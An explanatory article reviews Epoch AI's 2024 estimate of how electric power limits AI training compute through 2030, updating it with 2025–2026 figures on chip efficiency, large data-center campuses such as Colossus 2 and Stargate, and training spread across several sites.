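# Power supply as a limit on AI training in Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?"

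## The question Epoch asked, and how gigawatts become training compute

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that run together for weeks or months, and the chips need electricity the whole time. Each generation of models has tended to use more chips than the last, so electric power could become the thing that stops the next one from growing. On 20 August 2024 the research institute Epoch AI published an estimate of where that stop would come, in a report by Jaime Sevilla and co-authors, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*

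The report measures a model's size by its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, and an earlier Epoch AI study had recommended 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for forecasts. Sevilla and his co-authors asked whether growth of about 4x a year was technically feasible through 2030. They concluded that it probably was, and that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) would be possible by then. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2e21 FLOP in 2019 and GPT-4 took about 2e25 in 2023, a 10,000-fold increase. A 2e29 FLOP run would be another 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4.

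"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" examines four possible limits on AI training: electric power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and a "latency wall", the minimum training time set by unavoidable delays in the computation. Of the four, power gave the lowest ceiling on training compute.

The power analysis covers training runs inside the United States, though Epoch noted that developers might later prefer other countries. Chinese providers, for example, had installed more than a terawatt of generating capacity in a decade. Epoch did not consider whether anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. The report's ranges are 80% intervals, meaning Epoch assigned a 10% chance to the true value being below the range and a 10% chance to it being above.

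### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, and utilities bill it in kilowatt-hours. An average American household uses about 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, or a little under 1,200 watts on average.

On a given set of chips, a given amount of training takes a roughly fixed amount of energy, so halving the length of the run doubles the power it needs. Epoch's constraint is on power rather than total energy, because power plants, transmission lines and transformers can each deliver only so much at any one moment.

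That maximum is the power capacity, and it is usually well above average use. American power plants had a combined capacity of about 1,200 GW when Epoch wrote, but in 2023 they generated 4,178 terawatt-hours, an average of 477 GW. The average is lower because sun, wind and water are intermittent and demand varies. Data centers similarly draw about 40% to 60% of their rated capacity on average. Epoch's figures for training runs are capacities, meaning the power a site must be able to supply when every chip is working hard. Comparing them with figures for average consumption can therefore mislead by a factor of about two.

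### The conversion

Once the power supply is known, the size of the largest run follows from one multiplication:

*training compute = (power ÷ watts per chip) × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training*

The term in brackets is the number of chips the supply can run. FLOP/s is a chip's speed in operations per second, not the total number it performs. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch used a utilization of 40%.

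Watts per chip includes the power used by supporting equipment. The Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, is rated at 700 watts. Its server also contains ordinary processors and networking equipment. To account for these, Epoch used the specifications of an Nvidia cluster with 1,016 H100s and an expected draw of 1.4 megawatts (MW), which is 1.96 times the rating of the chips alone. For cooling and power distribution, Epoch assumed a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2. PUE is the total power of the data center divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Multiplying 700 by 1.96 and by 1.2 gives 1,646 watts, which Epoch rounded to 1,700.

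xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, a much larger cluster, provides a check. It had a peak capacity of around 150 MW when it held at least 100,000 H100s, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch. That is at most about 1,500 watts per chip, about a tenth below Epoch's figure.

Meta disclosed the training details of Llama 3.1 405B, so we can test the whole formula on it. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At 1,700 watts each, the chips needed 27 MW. Meta used 16-bit numbers, and an H100's peak speed with those is about 1e15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the chips would perform 4e25 FLOP in 72 days, which is close to Epoch's own estimate of 3.8e25.

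### How much power a run of 2e29 FLOP would need

Epoch based its estimate of demand on Llama 3.1, which took 3.8e25 FLOP to train. If training compute grew 4.1x a year for six years, it would increase nearly 5,000-fold, to about 2e29 FLOP. Power would rise much less, for three reasons.

Between 2010 and 2024, the peak FLOP/s per watt of the chips used in machine learning improved by about 28% a year, and at that pace it would improve by another factor of 4 in six years. Developers were also moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast for the same power. Training runs had been getting 20% longer each year, which would triple their length over six years and spread the same energy over more days.

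Together these give 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives a little over 200, and multiplying that by 27 MW gives about 6 GW. For comparison, Epoch AI found that the industrial plants that used the most power in 2024, such as aluminum smelters, drew around 1 GW each.

The compute growth rate affects this result more than any of the three discounts because it compounds over six years. The same arithmetic gives 4.6 GW if compute grows 4x a year, and nearly 18 GW, for a run of about 6e29 FLOP, if it grows 5x a year.

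### How much training 5 GW would buy

The same formula can also give the largest training run that a known power supply allows. Epoch's example is a 5 GW campus, meaning a group of data-center buildings on one site with a shared power supply. At 1,700 watts each, the campus could run 2.9 million H100s. Epoch assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient and work in 8-bit numbers, so every 1,700 watts would deliver 8e15 FLOP/s at peak. At 40% utilization, the campus would perform about 9e21 useful operations a second. Over 100 days, about the length of training runs in 2024, that makes roughly 8e28 FLOP. Epoch's own estimate was 7e28, and it reached the headline figure of 2e29 by assuming a run of more than 300 days.

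Three hundred days is longer than Epoch assumes elsewhere in the report. Epoch generally assumes that training runs will last two to nine months, and in the chapter on chips it expected them to stay under six months unless hardware or software progress slowed. At 5 GW, a nine-month run still gives about 1.9e29 FLOP, but six months gives 1.3e29 and two months only 4e28. A 5 GW campus therefore reaches 2e29 only if its owner commits it to one model for most of a year.

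### The three discounts since 2024

The 2024 report's assumption that chips would become 4 times as efficient over six years has held up well. Epoch AI's summary of its 2025 forecast with EPRI reported efficiency gains of 26% a year across a broad set of chips and 40% a year among the leading AI chips. Over six years, 26% a year compounds to the same factor of 4, and 40% compounds to 7.5, which would cut the 6 GW requirement to about 3 GW.

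These rates describe new chips, but a campus that takes several years to fill will also hold older ones. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, at about 1.1 GW and the computing speed of roughly 700,000 H100s. That is close to 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent (the computing speed of one H100), only slightly below the 2024 figure of 1,700 watts. One site is weak evidence of a trend, but it gives a reason to doubt that all the chips running in 2030 will be four times as efficient as an H100.

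The factor of 2 for number formats looks conservative. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* breaks down the savings of the past ten years: 12x from more efficient hardware, 8x from lower-precision formats and 4x from longer runs. Six years at those rates would yield a combined factor of about 36, where the 2024 report assumed 24, and most of the difference comes from the formats. Epoch chose to leave out 4-bit training, which researchers had demonstrated but which might not prove useful in practice. Newer chips may also gain more from 8-bit arithmetic than the H100 did. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, put the advantage over 16-bit at 4.4x on Nvidia's Rubin chips in the discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He also guessed that Anthropic had trained some of its recent models in 16-bit numbers. If so, a leading developer trained those models without a saving that Epoch expected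 to become standard.

Run length is the weakest of the three. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by 1.4x a year since 2020, faster than the 2024 report assumed. It also found that this growth has a natural limit, because a developer who wants a model ready by a certain date can either start early and train for longer or start late with better chips and algorithms. Epoch's central estimates were that algorithms improve 3x a year and the computing speed a dollar buys improves 1.35x, or about 4x together. In the simplest version of this trade-off, a run of *T* years is worth *T* × 4.05^(−*T*), which is greatest when *T* is 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years. This matches Epoch's published figure of 8.6 months, which has a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months. If the trend since 2020 continued, runs would reach that length around May 2027.

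Epoch and EPRI therefore assumed in their 2025 forecast that run length would grow by only 10% to 20% a year. The 2024 report's tripling is at the top of that range. At 10% a year, runs become 1.8 times as long in six years, and the power needed for 2e29 FLOP rises from 6 GW to more than 9 GW. Epoch AI also raised the possibility that developers will respond to the limit by training smaller models than the trend implies.

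In their 2025 forecast, EPRI and Epoch combined these revisions. They divided compute growth of 4.2x a year by efficiency gains of 33% to 52% a year, which include the move to lower-precision numbers, and by the slower growth in run length. The result is that power for the largest run grows 2.3x to 2.9x a year. The historical rate was 2.2x a year. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW in early 2023, and the largest runs of 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW. EPRI and Epoch therefore forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

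The 2024 report's 6 GW falls toward the lower end of that range. The agreement provides only limited support, since Epoch worked on both estimates and both extend the same trend in compute. The 2025 forecast also covers only demand. Epoch did not model constraints on power supply in detail, cautioned that growth on this scale might not be feasible by 2030, and referred readers to the 2024 report for the supply side.

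### Where training compute stands in late 2026

All of this rests on compute continuing to grow at 4x a year or more, and on that the recent record is mixed. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several hundred notable models, among them these:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9e21 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 |
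| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5e26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1e26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0e26 |

If training compute had grown 4.1x a year from Llama 3.1, the largest model of July 2025 would have used about 1.6e26 FLOP. xAI used about three times that for Grok 4. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but by the end of 2026 the same trend reaches about 1.1e27 FLOP, about twice what Grok 4 used. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so a larger run may exist.

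The pause happened partly because developers had other uses for their chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Training models to reason, which is done after the main training run, offered similar gains for far less compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its main training run than GPT-4.5 had, and Josh You expected no main training run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027.

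In a rare first-hand disclosure, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

According to backslashN, Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes training done after the main run. Nesov replied that "most" still means the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

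By the formula above, a training run of 1e26 FLOP over a hundred days on H100s would take about 25 MW with 8-bit numbers, or 50 MW with 16-bit. Even the larger figure is less than a twentieth of the capacity at New Carlisle, so power supply did not limit the size of most of these models.

This is relevant to when anyone will reach Epoch's ceiling, but it doesn't lower the ceiling, which is about what the power supply would permit. Going from 5e26 FLOP at the end of 2026 to 2e29 at the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase, or about 4.5x a year. Starting from 1e26, it would take 6.7x a year. Total spending is still rising at roughly the old pace. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, against $433 million in all of 2023.

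## How much power one data-center campus could have by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, enough for a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The low end of the compute range corresponds to 1 GW for two months. On Epoch's central assumptions, 5 GW for nine months gives only about 2e29 FLOP, so reaching 3e29 FLOP also requires better chips or a longer run. The 1 to 5 GW range comes from the report's summary, but the body concludes that 2 to 5 GW is feasible.

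Epoch looked at campuses powered by a plant on or next to the site (on-site generation) and at campuses powered by the local grid.

### The evidence in 2024

Amazon had the largest on-site deal, a contract for up to 960 MW from the 2.5 GW nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus. That was 35 times the 27 MW Meta needed for Llama 3.1. Two utilities challenged the deal, arguing that it let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs. They wanted to limit Amazon to the 300 MW it was already buying. Epoch warned that such disputes might delay other on-site deals. Amazon has since contracted for more power from the same plant, 1,920 MW for $18 billion over 17 years (Galileo Research, 2026).

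Few other plants could support a contract of that size. Epoch counted at least 27 in the US with capacity above 2.5 GW, up to the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee dam in Washington. Long-term contracts probably commit much of their output to other customers. An expert also told Epoch that the country had little spare capacity.

Epoch found only two US power plants above 3 GW built since 2000. One of them, the West County Energy Center in Florida, got its construction permit in March 2006 and finished its third unit in July 2011, a little over five years later. Epoch therefore thought it unlikely that any existing or planned plant could supply an adjacent data center of more than 3 GW by 2030, though a determined company might build its own plant.

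To estimate how much power a larger campus could draw from a local grid, Epoch used Northern Virginia as a guide. The region is the largest data-center hub in the US, with nearly 300 data centers and a combined peak capacity of 5 GW. Dominion, its main utility, expected data-center load to quadruple in fifteen years, or grow about 10% a year, which would bring the region to roughly 9 GW by 2030. Epoch rounded this to 10 GW. Epoch doubted that one campus or local network could get more than that, because it would need about as much power as all the data centers in Northern Virginia put together.

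Epoch relied on company statements for the size of individual sites. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, had said that some places in the country could support a 1 GW data center but that a 5 GW site would be hard to find. Epoch also cited a press report that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a campus named Stargate, which might open in 2028 and need as much as 5 GW by 2030.

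The list of 27 plants, the five-year construction time and the 5 GW already connected in Northern Virginia are physical evidence that supports a campus of 1 GW or somewhat more. Dominion's growth rate is a forecast, and utilities can revise forecasts sharply. Georgia Power once said it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier. The only direct evidence for 5 GW on one site was a press report about tentative plans and a comment from an executive who thought such a site would be hard to find. Northern Virginia supports it only indirectly, because its data centers averaged about 17 MW each, and a grid that can serve hundreds of loads of that size can't necessarily deliver the same total to one point.

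### What companies have built since

Epoch now tracks individual AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It ranks them by IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment alone. The 2024 range, however, is for total site power, which is IT power multiplied by the PUE. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a PUE of about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

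According to Epoch AI, the largest site in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, owns it. The table lists it with three other large campuses. The table's totals are the IT figures multiplied by 1.2 for Amazon and Microsoft and by 1.4 for the other two.

| Site and chip owner | Operating: IT power | Operating: total | Planned: IT power | Planned: total | Expected completion |
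|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1.7 GW | 1,531 MW | 2.1 GW | Early 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1.2 GW | 1,925 MW | 2.3 GW | Early 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | Complete |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 369 MW | 0.4 GW | 2,263 MW | 2.7 GW | Mid-2028 |

By these estimates, three campuses passed 1 GW of total power about four years before Epoch's 2030 date. These figures are capacities, and actual use averages 60% to 80% of capacity.

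Building data-center campuses has taken much less than the five years Epoch found for a large power plant. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records land clearing in February 2025 and 946 MW of IT power in June 2026, about 16 months later. Amazon took about 25 months to reach 910 MW at New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Abilene took 29 months to reach 824 MW.

In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A Google site held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW, New Carlisle took it in June 2025 with 398 MW, and Colossus 2 had raised it to about 950 MW by the time of the analysis. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found slightly slower growth over a longer period, with the power needs of the leading systems doubling every year. At that rate, the largest system would need 9 GW in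 2030.

The projects now under construction will not keep up with the ten-month doubling. If the record grew at that rate for another two years, it would reach nearly 5 GW of IT power by mid-2028. Fairwater, the largest planned site that Epoch tracks, would have less than half of that. Epoch lists a planned site only after construction has started, so a larger one could still appear, but it would have to be built unusually fast to open by mid-2028.

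Fairwater's schedule has also slipped. Epoch AI projected 3.3 GW by late 2027 in *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025). The current projection is about half a year later and, assuming a PUE of 1.2, about 0.6 GW lower.

### Stargate and the larger announcements

Stargate is now a group of campuses, none of them near the 5 GW in the 2024 press report. In September 2025 OpenAI announced five more sites, which brought planned capacity to about 7 GW over three years, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). By April 2026 the plans had grown to more than 9 GW of total power across seven US sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The largest, in New Mexico, would have 2.2 GW. OpenAI had also dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW and moved the planned extra capacity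 elsewhere.

Abilene was the only Stargate site operating in April. Epoch first put its total power at 0.6 GW, then halved the figure within a week because of a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two began operating around the start of November, based mainly on how long the earlier buildings took. So Stargate has about 1.2 GW of total power in operation, out of more than 9 GW planned. Developers had started work on most of the rest by April, though in Lordstown, Ohio, they had only cleared land.

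Campuses of 5 GW or more have only been announced or are early in their first phase. SpaceX has proposed a campus of up to 6 GW in Cochise County, Arizona, which Elon Musk calls Colossus 3. It still needed the county's approval in late November 2026, and the state's attorney general had asked the county to delay its vote, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The Emirati company G42 plans a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and work has begun on the first 1 GW.

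Plans like these often shrink. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that companies will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW and that half of those will reach their planned capacity, leaving only about a quarter of the planned power in active use. This average across all proposals is a poor guide to any one site, and campuses already under construction should do better.

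Even claims about finished capacity need checking. In January 2026, Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would grow to 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch estimated the cluster's IT power at 239 MW that January and 490 MW in April.

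### Gas turbines in Memphis

xAI built quickly in Memphis partly because it did not wait for a large grid connection. In 2024 it took over a closed appliance factory and installed 100,000 H100s there in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. This was Colossus 1. The factory's grid connection supplied 8 MW, about a twentieth of what a cluster of that size needs at its peak. A dozen or so gas turbines on the site covered the remaining load, as Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* describes.

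xAI placed the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch thinks it may have done so to get approval faster. By June 2026, Epoch calculated that the site's power equipment could support about 900 MW of IT power.

The site may get a larger grid connection. On 29 November 2026 Musk said a new high-voltage link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power company, would add almost 1 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that TVA had given no figure or date and that the last approval on record was for more than 100 MW. A week later, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost, Musk said the site's IT power would double in about 30 days. That would bring it to about 2.5 GW, well above the 1.5 GW that Epoch projects for early 2027.

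Gas turbines pollute the local air with nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the ones in Memphis are at the edge of a large city. Latitude Media wrote that Colossus had become the industry's benchmark for speed "at a steep environmental cost."

Other developers are also turning to on-site power. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas to avoid the wait for a grid connection, and Epoch expects this to save time but raise costs. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers across the US. Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generation, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that their sites were slower and more expensive than competitors'.

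These projects weaken one of Epoch's 2024 arguments. Epoch doubted that on-site generation would supply more than 3 GW because single large power stations are mostly committed to other customers or take around five years to build. But a developer can install many smaller turbines in stages as the buildings go up. Northern Virginia's grid is also a less useful comparison for a campus that generates its own power. Both points weaken the case against a 10 GW campus, although no site that Epoch lists as under construction would have even a third of that power.

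### Whether 1 to 5 GW still looks right

The bottom of the range is now too low for the largest campus of 2030, because Colossus 2 is already well past 1 GW. The 2 GW figure in the body of the 2024 report is a better lower limit, because three of the campuses in the table should exceed it by mid-2028 if they are finished on schedule.

The top of the range, 5 GW, still looks about right. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would mean slightly less than doubling Fairwater's planned power in two and a half years, which is much slower than the recent trend. A campus that broke ground in 2028 could also be running by then. More than 5 GW is possible, but depends on projects like Colossus 3 getting approval and power on time.

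A 2e29 FLOP training run on one campus needs power at the top of this range. With the 2.7 GW planned for Fairwater and the chips Epoch expected for 2030, the run would take nearly a year and a half, longer than developers are likely to spend on one run. Without a larger campus, a developer would have to combine several sites.

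## How much power several sites could pool, and whether they could train one model

A developer that splits a training run across sites can draw on several regional grids at once. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best-supplied company in the US could gather about 8 GW for one run by 2030, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. With the chips Epoch expected for 2030, a run using 8 GW would perform 2e29 FLOP in about five months.

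### From national capacity to one run

US data centers drew a little over 20 GW on average when Epoch AI made its estimate. If that was 40% to 60% of their rated capacity, their combined capacity was 33 to 50 GW. Epoch used 40 GW as its central figure.

North American data-center capacity grew about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and developers planned growth of 32% a year for 2024 and 2025. Two utilities in Northern Virginia expected 10% to 17%. Goldman Sachs forecast 15% for the United States, as did EPRI in its scenario of rapid AI growth. Epoch judged 10% to 30% achievable and used 15%, which would raise capacity from 40 GW to about 90 GW in six years.

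AI accounted for about 3 GW of the 40 GW, and ordinary internet and cloud services took the rest. Forecasts for those other uses centered on growth of 8% to 11% a year. Epoch used 8%, which would bring the other uses to about 60 GW by 2030 and leave 30 GW for AI. At 11%, they would reach nearly 70 GW and leave about 20 GW.

No company would have all 30 GW. Epoch estimated that Google owned about a third of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024, the largest share of any company, and assumed that the leader in 2030 would have the same share of AI power. It also assumed that the leader could use 80% of its share for training, because a company might use as much compute to serve last year's models as it had used to train them. If training compute quadruples every year, training would then use four times as much compute as serving users. A third of 30 GW, times 80%, gives the leader about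 8 GW for training.

The range around 8 GW is wide mainly because AI's portion is the difference between two large forecasts. The table varies only the growth rate of total capacity and keeps other uses at 60 GW.

| Growth per year | US capacity in 2030 | Left for AI | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 11 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% | 90 GW | 30 GW | 8 GW |
| 22% | 132 GW | 72 GW | 19 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 133 GW | 35 GW |

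From the first row to the last, total capacity rises less than threefold, while AI's portion rises twelvefold. Epoch also varied the other inputs, including the fraction of AI power that one run could use (16% to 40%), and this widened the range to 2–45 GW.

### What newer figures do to the estimate

The starting point has held up. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), written for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024. That is an average of 22 GW, or about 44 GW of capacity if they use half of it on average.

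The growth rate now looks low. Smith and colleagues forecast 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, which would require 148 GW of grid connections and growth of 22% a year. Using 22% in the 2024 calculation gives AI 72 GW and the largest training run 19 GW. However, they based the forecast on expected shipments of servers and chips and did not model whether the grid could power them, so it is better evidence of demand than of supply. In a forecast published by S&P Global, 451 Research expected grid demand from Virginia's data centers to reach 12.1 GW in 2025, up from 9.3 GW in 2024. Epoch had projected about 10 GW for northern Virginia in 2030.

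AI's power use has also grown quickly. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, allowed for cooling and other equipment, and calculated that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. That equals the 2024 forecast for American AI in 2030, but the 30 GW covers the whole world and includes any chips not yet running.

Estimates for the US alone are less settled. Huq (2025) reported that EPRI and Epoch put US AI demand at 5 GW in August 2025 and thought it could pass 50 GW by 2030. The 5 GW may be closer to average use than to capacity. EPRI's 2026 study, summarized by Energy Central, attributed 15% to 25% of data-center power use to AI, which would be roughly 4 to 7 GW on average in 2025. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, wrote that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues.

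So 30 GW for American AI was probably too low, but 80% was probably too high for the share of its power that one company could put into one run. Smith and colleagues assumed that training took 35% of the power of AI servers in 2024 and would take only 20% in 2030, because the power used to serve users is growing faster. Ostrovsky reported that final training runs used less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments and unreleased models took the rest. These figures are averages, and a company could still use most of its chips for one run for a few months. But if the leader used only 20% of its power for the run, the 19 GW in the table would shrink to about 5 GW. The two corrections roughly cancel, so 8 GW remains a reasonable central estimate.

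OpenAI's growth also suggests that one company could have enough power for an 8 GW training run by the end of 2030. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. These figures probably cover only IT power, so the 2025 total with cooling was around 2.5 GW. OpenAI would need 10 GW to put 8 GW, or 80% of its capacity, into one run. Its capacity would have to grow only about 32% a year to reach that by the end of 2030, but it roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025.

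### How sites share one training run

In each step of training, the model processes a batch of text and the chips calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training changes). A developer can spread this work across sites through data parallelism, which means putting a full copy of the model at every site and sending each site part of the batch. Each site calculates its own gradient, then the sites add their gradients together and make the same update to every copy. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch.

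The sites exchange gradients only once per training step. The duration of each exchange depends on latency, the time a signal needs to travel between sites, and bandwidth, the amount of data the connection can carry per second.

To estimate latency, Epoch AI deliberately assumed a pessimistic case, an 11,000 km loop of fiber joining all the major US data-center hubs. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so one trip around the loop takes 55 milliseconds. The sites need one trip to add up the gradients and another to distribute the total, so each exchange takes 110 milliseconds. A 300-day training run could fit about 240 million exchanges.

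Epoch assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that size the model would see about 1.4e16 tokens. Under a common rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, a model should have one parameter for every 20 training tokens, which here means 7e14 parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

*6 × 7e14 × 1.4e16 ≈ 6e31 FLOP*

Distance alone would therefore not stop a run of 2e29 FLOP, which is about 300 times smaller.

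Bandwidth is the tighter limit. If each parameter's gradient takes 8 bits, then

*time per exchange = 2 × parameters × 8 bits ÷ bandwidth + 110 milliseconds*

A leading network switch of 2024 could carry 51.2 terabits per second. With one such switch on each link, a model of 16 trillion parameters would need about 5 seconds per exchange. In 300 days it could complete about 5 million exchanges and train on 3e14 tokens, which is the right amount of data for its size. This run would use 3e28 FLOP. A larger model would need more data but have time for fewer exchanges, so 3e28 FLOP is the maximum with one switch per link.

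The largest possible training run grows almost in proportion to bandwidth, and a developer can buy more bandwidth. Based on a Google network, Epoch AI thought that 8 to 32 switches per link were achievable, and it expected each switch to become 7 to 17 times as fast by 2030. It estimated a bandwidth of 4 to 20 petabits per second (a petabit is 1,000 terabits), which would allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, a range entirely above 2e29.

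Both calculations are uncertain because they assume a batch size of 60 million tokens, a figure based on speculation about GPT-4. Halving the batch size would halve the bandwidth limit and cut the latency limit to a quarter. Larger batches would raise both limits, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns per step.

### A 10 GW network on paper

In October 2025 Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov designed a network of data centers in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. They picked 23 gas plants in the eastern US, from Illinois to Georgia and the Philadelphia area, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. A developer would build a data center near each plant and connect the data centers with 4,800 km of fiber. Together the sites would have 10 GW of power.

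Spare capacity here is an average over the year. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year, but it runs when local demand peaks, so a data center relying on it would have to cut back at those times. Sevilla and Troynikov thought these particular plants were unlikely to provide that much capacity, but used them as a sign of how much power might be available nearby.

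They also cited Norris and colleagues (2025), who estimated that the existing grid could serve 76 GW of new data centers nationwide if the centers throttled their chips for about 22 hours a year. Idle chips are expensive, but a training run spread over many sites could move some work away from a strained region. Ostrovsky noted that if such cutbacks were easy, data centers would already be making them.

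The 10 GW would power about 3.7 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the current generation when Sevilla and Troynikov wrote. At 30% utilization, they would perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4. The design's example model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

Sevilla and Troynikov extrapolated from research on batch size to a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. The run then needs about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each. They wanted the exchange of gradients between sites to add no more than about 5%, or 250 milliseconds, to each step. A trip around the network takes 24 milliseconds. Sending 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion parameters over links of 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds more. The total is about 220 milliseconds, which would add at most five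 days to the run, and less if the sites begin sending gradients while they are still calculating.

Links of 6 petabits per second would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but they would be cheap next to everything else:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fiber | $290 million |
| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Building the data centers | $90 billion |
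| Servers | $150 billion |

The network's $410 million is less than 1% of the cost of the buildings alone.

This design does not reach 2e29 FLOP, mainly because it uses 2025 hardware and lower utilization. Under the 2024 report's assumptions about 2030 chips, the same 10 GW would give about 1.6e29 FLOP in 100 days.

### Sending less data

A developer without such fast links can make the sites communicate less. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which cuts average traffic by a factor of up to 500. Sites can also round gradients to 4 bits or send only the largest ones. Streaming DiLoCo synchronizes one part of the model while the rest keeps training.

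Unlike ordinary data parallelism, these methods change the training itself, and the model usually learns somewhat less from the same compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is like losing a third of the training compute. If the same relationship held for 23 sites, a developer would need about 1.8 times as much compute for the same result. A company spending $240 billion on buildings and servers would therefore do much better to spend $410 million on fiber than to use these methods.

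The methods matter more to groups that pool computers over the internet. Their largest training runs had used 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP by the end of 2025, around a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. Epoch AI found that these runs were growing about 20x a year but thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because the groups could not gather enough chips.

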